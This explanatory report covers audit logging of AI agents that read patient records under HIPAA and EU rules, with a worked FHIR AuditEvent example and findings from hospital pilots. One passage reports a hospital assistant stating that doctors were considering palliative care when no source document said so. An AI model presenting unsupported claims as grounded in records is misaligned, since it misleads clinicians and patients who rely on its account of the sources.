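On 24 November 2026 the Parliament approved a separate package, Omnibus IV, which still needs the Council's formal approval. Le Monde Informatique's *RGPD* (2026) reports that it will exempt certain companies with fewer than 1,000 employees from keeping a full register of how they use personal data, except for high-risk activities. The exemption would leave Article 5(2) in place, so a company without records would still have to prove that it had complied. Some companies may nevertheless conclude that they can do without logs as well, because in *Pankki S* the CJEU treated the bank's log data as corresponding to the records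 that the register duty covers.

Ponce Del Castillo (2026) warns in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe’s Digital Safeguards* that reducing a controller's duty to document may make violations harder to prove, particularly for workers. If a company stops recording which agents use employees' data and for what purpose, an employee may not know there is a log to request.

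## Keeping logs of agents that handle patient data

In the United States, the main law on the privacy of medical records is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). It applies to covered entities (health insurers, most care providers and the clearinghouses that process claims) and to business associates, the contractors that handle patient data for them. It covers protected health information (PHI), meaning any health information these organizations hold that identifies a person. HIPAA's Privacy Rule limits who may use or receive PHI, and its Security Rule sets out how to protect electronic PHI.

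Suppose Dr Osei, at an American hospital, asks an agent whether a patient has ever reacted badly to penicillin. The agent searches the patient's record, reads 40 documents and answers that a discharge letter from 2014 mentions a rash. Seven HIPAA duties affect what the hospital should log about this run. This section takes the wording of the security duties from the eCFR's *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*, a continuously updated edition of federal regulations, and the wording of the privacy and breach duties from the Code of Federal Regulations (2021).

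| Duty | Section of 45 CFR Part 164 | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Audit controls | 312(b) | Mechanisms that record and examine activity in systems that contain or use electronic PHI |
| Activity review | 308(a)(1)(ii)(D) | Procedures for regularly reviewing audit logs, access reports and incident reports |
| Unique user identification | 312(a)(2)(i) | A unique name or number for identifying and tracking each user |
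| Minimum necessary | 502(b) | Reasonable efforts to limit PHI to what the purpose needs |
| Accounting of disclosures | 528 | A list, on request, of certain disclosures in the past six years |
| Breach risk assessment | 402 | An assessment of at least four factors before an organisation may conclude that an improper use was not a breach |
| Documentation | 316(b) | Six years' retention of the documents that the Security Rule requires |

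### Recording activity and reading the record

The audit-controls duty is a single sentence and doesn't specify which fields to log. It covers every system that contains or uses electronic PHI, so it applies to the agent's harness and log store as well as to the hospital's record system. An organisation may choose its measures according to its size, its costs and the risks. It must have a procedure for regular review, but the rule doesn't say how often.

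The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has penalised organisations that recorded activity but did not review the records. In February 2017, Memorial Healthcare System in Florida agreed to pay $5.5 million. Somebody had used the login of a former employee of an affiliated doctor's office to open patient records daily from April 2011 to April 2012, affecting about 80,000 people. HHS put the total affected by improper access at 115,143. It found that Memorial had not regularly reviewed records of system activity, although Memorial's own risk analyses had identified this risk between 2007 and 2012.

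Montefiore Medical Center in New York paid $4.75 million in 2024. An employee had stolen and sold the data of 12,517 patients in 2013, and the hospital found out only in 2015, after the police told it about one of the patients. HHS again cited a failure to monitor system activity. Both settlements covered several alleged failings, so the sums were not for the unread logs alone.

The Memorial case could easily happen again with an agent. If a hospital stops using an agent without cancelling its credentials, a scheduled job can go on opening patient records every night. Nobody notices because the account did the same when the agent was in use. Checking each month whether every account that reads patient records belongs to an agent still in service would reveal the problem.

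HHS proposed a much stricter Security Rule in January 2025. The proposal would remove most of the distinction between "required" measures and "addressable" ones, which an organisation may replace or omit if it documents why they are unreasonable in its circumstances. It would also require organisations to monitor activity in real time and alert staff to signs of unauthorised access. HHS also said that organisations should include AI tools that handle electronic PHI in their risk analyses. The text in force on 4 June 2026 contained no amendment made after 2013, so none of these changes had taken effect.

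### The agent's identity or the clinician's

The Security Rule restricts access to "persons or software programs" that have been granted rights, and it defines a user as a person or entity with authorised access. A hospital can therefore give an agent its own account instead of letting it work under the clinician's permissions.

*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a system of the second kind at Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels. When a clinician opens the assistant, the hospital's record system issues it a token limited by the clinician's role, the selected patient and the application's permissions, so the assistant can read only what the clinician could already read.

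This is a good way to limit access, but it can produce a misleading log. If the entries for Dr Osei's question contain only her name, they show her opening 40 documents in three seconds. A privacy officer might suspect her of copying the file. In a later malpractice case, a lawyer might argue that she had read all 40 and ignored one. If the agent instead has its own account with no link to a clinician, nobody can tell who wanted the information.

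Every log entry should therefore name the agent as the reader and Dr Osei as the person who asked. The agent can still use her permissions, but agents should not share an account.

### Forty documents for one answer

The log entry for the penicillin question should record the agent's search and list the documents it returned, with their versions. A record of the search alone is too little, because the same search next month will return newer documents and possibly corrected versions of old ones.

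The log should also record which documents reached each stage. Suppose the search returns 63 documents and the agent opens 40, the harness fits 31 of those into the model's input for the final answer, and the answer cites one. If a letter recording a much worse reaction was among the nine that the harness left out, the hospital has to fix the harness, but if it was among the 31, the model overlooked it.

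The Brussels assistant has this kind of limit. For each question, it selects up to 20 of the hospital's documents and adds them to the input until they reach 50,000 characters. During the pilot, one clinician complained that the assistant seemed unable to access pathology reports. An omission report led to the discovery that this was because the hospital's data interface had not indexed the pathology results correctly.

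Agents also change how much access is normal. Clinicians in Brussels sent the assistant 20,225 messages between 8 May and 13 October 2025. If the assistant read up to 20 documents per message, it made as many as 404,500 reads, or about 2,500 a day. With a rule that flags any clinician who opens an unusual number of documents, the privacy office would either get too many alerts or have to raise the threshold and miss real snooping. Separate thresholds for people and agents avoid this, provided that the log records whether a person or an agent opened each document.

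#### Whether the agent needed all forty

Under HHS guidance, the minimum-necessary rule doesn't apply when PHI is disclosed to, or requested by, a healthcare provider for treatment. If Dr Osei's agent asks another hospital for the patient's file, the exception applies.

But an agent that reads its own hospital's records is using PHI, and the exception in the regulation mentions only disclosures and requests. For internal uses, the Privacy Rule requires the hospital to decide which staff need which categories of information. The exception also doesn't obviously cover the 40 documents that the hospital sends to the company hosting the model, because that company isn't a healthcare provider. How HHS would apply these provisions to an agent is unsettled, and a hospital would be unwise to rely on the exception for everything an agent does.

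The agent could check the patient's allergy list first and search the notes only if the list is empty or unclear. The log would then show a reason for the wider search. The hospital could also exclude some sources by default, such as couples therapy notes, which are rarely needed to answer a question about penicillin.

### One access in the AuditEvent format

Hospitals can use an existing format for these entries, the AuditEvent record type in FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health data. The word "agent" is confusing here, because in an AuditEvent it means any person, organisation or device that took part in the event. The record of Dr Osei's question therefore lists two agents, one of whom is Dr Osei.

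The table shows how a hospital might fill in the main elements, using the names from release 5 of the standard. The values are invented.

| Element | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `action` | R | Somebody or something read data |
| `occurredPeriod` | 5 October 2026, 14:02:11 to 14:02:14 | When the reading took place |
| `recorded` | 5 October 2026, 14:02:14 | When the system wrote this entry |
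| `outcome` | Success | The system allowed the access |
| `authorization` | TREAT | The purpose was treatment |
| `patient` | Patient/4471 | Whose record it was |
| `agent` 1 | Device/chart-agent-07, `requestor` false | The AI agent that read the documents |
| `agent` 2 | Practitioner/osei, `requestor` true | The doctor who asked |
| `source` | Device/record-server | The system that reports the event |
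| `entity` 1 | The search terms | What the AI agent looked for |
| `entity` 2 to 41 | DocumentReference/8812/_history/3 and 39 others | The exact version of each document |
| `entity` 42 | Run R-5521 | The link to the harness's log |

The record server writes this entry, so the entry doesn't depend on the agent's account of what it read. For the same reason, it can't include which documents reached the model, which model it was or what the doctor saw. A reviewer has to use the run number to find those facts in the harness's log.

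The purpose code may also be unreliable. If the harness attaches TREAT to every request, the log will give treatment as the purpose even when a member of staff uses the agent to look up a neighbour. The hospital can check the code against the appointments list or the patient's care team.

### When the log is itself patient data

The AuditEvent above contains no diagnosis, but it is still PHI because it links a named patient to care at a particular hospital. Document titles can reveal more. For example, the title of a letter from an HIV clinic can suggest a diagnosis to someone who reads only the log.

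Some prompts and outputs are PHI only because the log links them to a patient. "What is the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for an adult?" isn't PHI by itself, but it becomes PHI if the harness stores it with the number of the patient whose chart was open, as most hospital systems would. A negative answer, such as "No recorded reaction to penicillin", is also PHI once the log links it to a patient.

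A hospital can take data outside HIPAA by removing everything that could identify the patient. One accepted method is to remove the 18 kinds of identifier listed in *Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act Liability in the Age of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Schoolcraft, Meltzer and colleagues, 2026). These include names, record numbers and all dates directly related to the person except the year. An audit log is nearly useless without dates, so the hospital should expect to treat the working log as PHI. It can make a copy without the identifiers for research or for testing a detector.

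Part of the log may belong to the patient's formal record. Patients have a right to see their "designated record set", which includes records that the organisation uses, in whole or in part, to make decisions about individuals. If Dr Osei prescribes a different antibiotic because of the agent's answer, the answer is probably part of that set wherever the hospital stores it, but a security entry that nobody used in the patient's care probably is not. The safest course is to copy any output that a clinician relied on into the chart, where the patient and the next doctor can find it. Schoolcraft and colleagues likewise recommend a chart note when AI output materially informs care.

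### The contract with the model's provider

If the model runs on another company's servers, the hospital sends PHI to that company with every prompt. HIPAA allows this only under a business associate agreement, a contract that binds the company to protect the data. Schoolcraft and colleagues stress that without one, pasting a patient's details into a chatbot can be an unauthorised disclosure even if the company never stores or looks at them. They report that 66% of US physicians use AI tools and that about 23% of health systems have such agreements for outside AI products. The gap is concerning, but it doesn't measure how many doctors are breaking the rules, because the first figure counts doctors and the second counts organisations.

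The agreement must limit how the company may use the data, require it to comply with the Security Rule and bind its subcontractors to the same restrictions. The company must report security incidents and breaches, and supply what the hospital needs to answer patients' requests. The required terms don't explicitly give the hospital a copy of the company's logs. A hospital that wants to investigate an agent should negotiate for:

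- the time, model version and request identifier of every call, in a form it can match to its own log
- a record of any employee or subcontractor who viewed a prompt or output
- a list of the copies the company keeps, including those for detecting abuse, with their deletion dates
- a promise to preserve records when the hospital reports an incident

The contract should also set a shorter deadline for reporting breaches. Under HIPAA, a business associate must tell the hospital without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovering a breach at the latest. The hospital then has up to 60 days from its own discovery to tell the patients. If both used the whole period, patients could learn of the breach 120 days after the company did. The total is shorter if the company is legally the hospital's agent, because the company's discovery then counts as the hospital's. (In this context an agent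 is someone who acts on the hospital's behalf under the general law of agency, and the term has nothing to do with AI.)

### When the agent opens the wrong file

Suppose three of the 40 documents belonged to another patient with the same name. Under HIPAA, an improper use of PHI is presumed to be a breach unless the organisation shows a low probability that the data was compromised. The organisation has to consider at least four factors, and the log can supply evidence for each.

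The first factor is what the data was and how easily it identifies someone, which the hospital can determine from the list of documents. The second is who received it. Here the recipients are the model's provider, which is under contract, and perhaps Dr Osei. The third is whether anyone actually acquired or viewed the data. That depends on what appeared on Dr Osei's screen, so a stored copy of the agent's answer is valuable. The last is how far the hospital has reduced the risk, for which it could use the provider's deletion record as evidence.

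An exception covers unintentional access made in good faith and within the scope of a person's authority, if no further improper use follows. The drafters wrote it for staff and others acting under an organisation's authority. The hospital could argue that Dr Osei accessed the data through a tool, but it should still do the assessment because it bears the burden of proof.

A hospital that leaves its logs unread could miss HIPAA's 60-day deadline for reporting a breach. HIPAA treats a breach as discovered on the first day that it is known to the organisation or "by exercising reasonable diligence would have been known". If an alert about mismatched patient numbers sat unopened for five months, HHS could argue that the 60 days began with the alert and ran out before anyone opened it.

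### Whether raw logs must survive six years

Section 316(b) of the HIPAA Security Rule requires organisations to keep their written policies and procedures for six years, along with the record of any "action, activity, or assessment" that the rule requires them to document. It doesn't specifically mention raw logs, although vendors often say that HIPAA requires organisations to keep audit logs for six years.

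The audit-controls duty requires a mechanism that records and examines system activity, but it doesn't specify that each resulting log entry is a required document. Log entries could still count, since a record of activity sounds like documentation of it, but the reading that excludes them seems to fit the text better. Under either reading, the hospital should keep its review procedures and evidence that it carried them out.

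Some entries are still worth keeping for six years, because HHS can generally seek a penalty for up to six years after a violation, and an accounting of disclosures can cover the same length of time. A sensible compromise is to keep the AuditEvent entries for six years and delete the full prompts and outputs much sooner, unless they are part of the patient's record. The three years suggested earlier for events without text would then be too short for an American hospital.

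### What patients can find out

HIPAA gives patients less information about access to their data than most would probably expect. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Accounting of disclosures of protected health information* (2020), a patient can ask for a list giving the date, recipient and purpose of each disclosure, with a brief description of the data. The list covers only data that left the organisation, and it omits disclosures made for treatment, payment or healthcare operations. HHS's *Right to an Accounting of Disclosures* confirms that organisations needn't document information used or disclosed for these purposes.

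Dr Osei's patient would therefore learn nothing from the list about the agent, the 40 documents or the company that hosts the model. The list would normally include a report of an infection that the agent sent to a public health authority. It would also include an e-mail that the agent sent to a stranger by mistake, since none of the exceptions covers it.

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed going further in a Federal Register notice (2011), which would have given patients an "access report" showing who had opened their electronic records. HHS never adopted the proposal, and said in 2018 that it intended to withdraw it.

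#### The European Health Data Space

The European Union adopted a right of this kind in the European Health Data Space Regulation (2025/327), which came into force on 26 March 2025, though most of its duties begin later. Article 9 entitles patients to learn which healthcare provider or other individual accessed their data through the services that health professionals will use, when they did so and which data they accessed. The information is free, can be provided by automatic notification, and must stay available for at least three years after each access. Member states may restrict this right in exceptional cases, for instance to protect a health professional from danger.

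Electronic health record systems must include a standard logging component. For each access, or group of accesses, the component must record who obtained the data, the categories of data, the date and time, and where the data came from. The system must also provide tools for analysing the log or connect to software that can analyse it.

| Date | What the rules on access and record systems cover |
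|---|---|
| 26 March 2029 | Patient summaries, electronic prescriptions and records of dispensed medicines |
| 26 March 2031 | Medical images, test results and discharge reports |

The drafters had access by people in mind, so the rules fit agents awkwardly. Because one entry may cover a group of accesses, a patient could see a single line for the 40 documents, which is easier to read than 40 lines. But that line might contain only the hospital's name or the doctor's, since the minimum contents don't include whether software read the documents. A hospital that wants patients to trust the list should label those entries, for example as "read by an AI assistant at Dr Osei's request".

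European hospitals will have to set up logging for agents that handle patient data while they prepare for the AI Act, which requires deployers to keep the logs of high-risk systems. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, cite an EU study in which 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act's obligations.

### What reviewers found in hospital logs

Hospitals have long tried to find improper accesses among millions of legitimate ones. In *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011), Daniel Fabbri and Kristen LeFevre looked for a reason, such as an appointment between the patient and the doctor, behind each access in a log from the University of Michigan Health System. Their method explained over 94% of the accesses. In a log of a million entries, that rate could still leave up to 60,000 for people to review.

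Aziz Boxwala and colleagues (2011) had privacy officers label 1,291 accesses as suspicious or appropriate, then trained two statistical models on them. They tested the models on 58 other accesses that earlier investigations had confirmed as improper. The models detected 76% and 79% of these, and a simpler baseline method detected none. The test included no legitimate accesses, so it didn't measure how often the models raise false alarms.

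Both approaches would need some adaptation for agents. An agent has no appointments, so the software should look for a link between the patient and the clinician who gave the instruction. For an agent that runs on a schedule, the software should check that the patient belongs to the group the job was meant to cover.

#### The Brussels pilot

Access logs can record who opened a file, but not whether a model's answer was good. Evidence from real hospitals on the quality of models' answers is scarce. *Large language models in healthcare quality management* (Knott, Krebs and Kerscher, 2026) cites a review of 519 evaluations of language models in healthcare, only 5% of which used data from real patient care.

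The Brussels hospital is one of the exceptions. In a one-month pilot, 28 physicians from nine specialties held 482 conversations with the assistant, and 18 of them used it daily. The system logged 1,630 messages, half of them answers. Physicians could rate each answer, choose a reason and add a comment. The project team dealt with reported problems as they arrived and reviewed them in monthly meetings.

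The physicians rated 47 of the 815 answers (5.8%), 25 positively and 22 negatively. Omission was the most common reason for a negative rating. The comments are more informative than the totals. One positive rating came with a complaint that the assistant had transcribed an eye operation wrongly, and another with a correction to its advice about a cancer drug, so counting only the ratings would have treated both answers as successes.

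One physician reported that the assistant had invented a statement that doctors were considering palliative care. The statement was true, but it did not appear in any document. If the reviewers had checked the answer only against the facts, they would have passed it. The list of sources shows that the assistant had no basis for the statement, and a similar invention about the next patient could just as easily be false.

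After the pilot, the hospital opened the assistant to all its physicians, nurses and students. Over about five months, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations and left 190 ratings, covering less than 1% of the answers. Griot and colleagues conclude that voluntary feedback isn't enough for continuous supervision and suggest sampling conversations or using other models to detect unsafe answers. Even a small random sample would probably reveal the common faults.

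#### Independent review in Nairobi

A hospital can learn whether an AI tool reduces errors by paying people to read the records. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom and colleagues, 2025) reports a study by OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. Penda's tool checked clinicians' notes during a visit and gave a green, yellow or red warning. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. A panel of 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who saw the warnings than among those who did not.

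The study also used the log of warnings to measure directly whether clinicians responded to them, by calculating the share of visits in which the last warning was still red. In the group that saw the warnings, this share fell from 35–40% to about 20%. The measure is imperfect because a clinician may have good reason to overrule the tool or may reword a note just to clear the warning. OpenAI also supplied the model behind the tool. Still, a hospital could calculate the same figure every week without asking anyone for a rating.

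### Full logs and limited copies

People investigating harm to a patient want a log of every word the model read and wrote. In the clinic's referral case, for instance, investigators could explain the missing blood test only once they had the model's exact input. But such a log contains a second copy of the patient's notes, which people responsible for privacy would prefer not to keep.

The Brussels pilot shows how protecting privacy can limit oversight. To find out what physicians used the assistant for, Griot and colleagues had a model classify the title and first message of each conversation. They left the answers and later messages unread to preserve patients' anonymity. This was enough to count summaries and searches, but it couldn't reveal a wrong answer that no physician had reported.

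Schoolcraft and colleagues recommend disabling data retention in approved AI tools. This is good advice for the vendor's copy, but a hospital that also applies it to its own log loses the evidence it would need after an error. The hospital can have the vendor retain nothing and still keep its own log. The Brussels hospital went further and ran the model on its own server, which cost $400,000, although Griot and colleagues estimate that smaller models could run on hardware costing less than $50,000.

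They also suggest reporting a suspected breach through a risk management process that would, if possible, "minimize discoverability", meaning the chance that the other side in a lawsuit can obtain the report. This advice is harder to defend. A hospital's lawyers may well want that, but patients who suffer harm need the underlying facts, so the hospital should keep the log itself outside any such process.

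Within the hospital, the agent's log can replace most copies with pointers, which give the identifiers and versions of the 40 documents already held in the record system. If the Brussels assistant had used its full allowance for every message, complete copies of its inputs would have contained about a billion characters of patients' notes. A list of the documents, at 40 bytes per entry, would take up about 16 megabytes. Pointers work only if the record system preserves old versions. The log must also record where the harness cut a document short, because an investigator could otherwise assume that the model received the last page.

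The model's answers aren't stored anywhere else, so the log has to keep their text for a while. The hospital can delete routine answers after a few months by destroying their encryption keys, and keep in the patient's chart any answers that a clinician relied on.

HIPAA allows clinicians to read a sample of these logs. It counts quality assessment, patient safety work and auditing as healthcare operations, for which a hospital can use protected health information without asking each patient. The minimum-necessary rule still applies to these reviews. A reviewer checking whether an agent's answers match their sources needs the answer and the cited passages, and can open the rest of the chart if the two disagree. The hospital should log that access too, under the reviewer's name.
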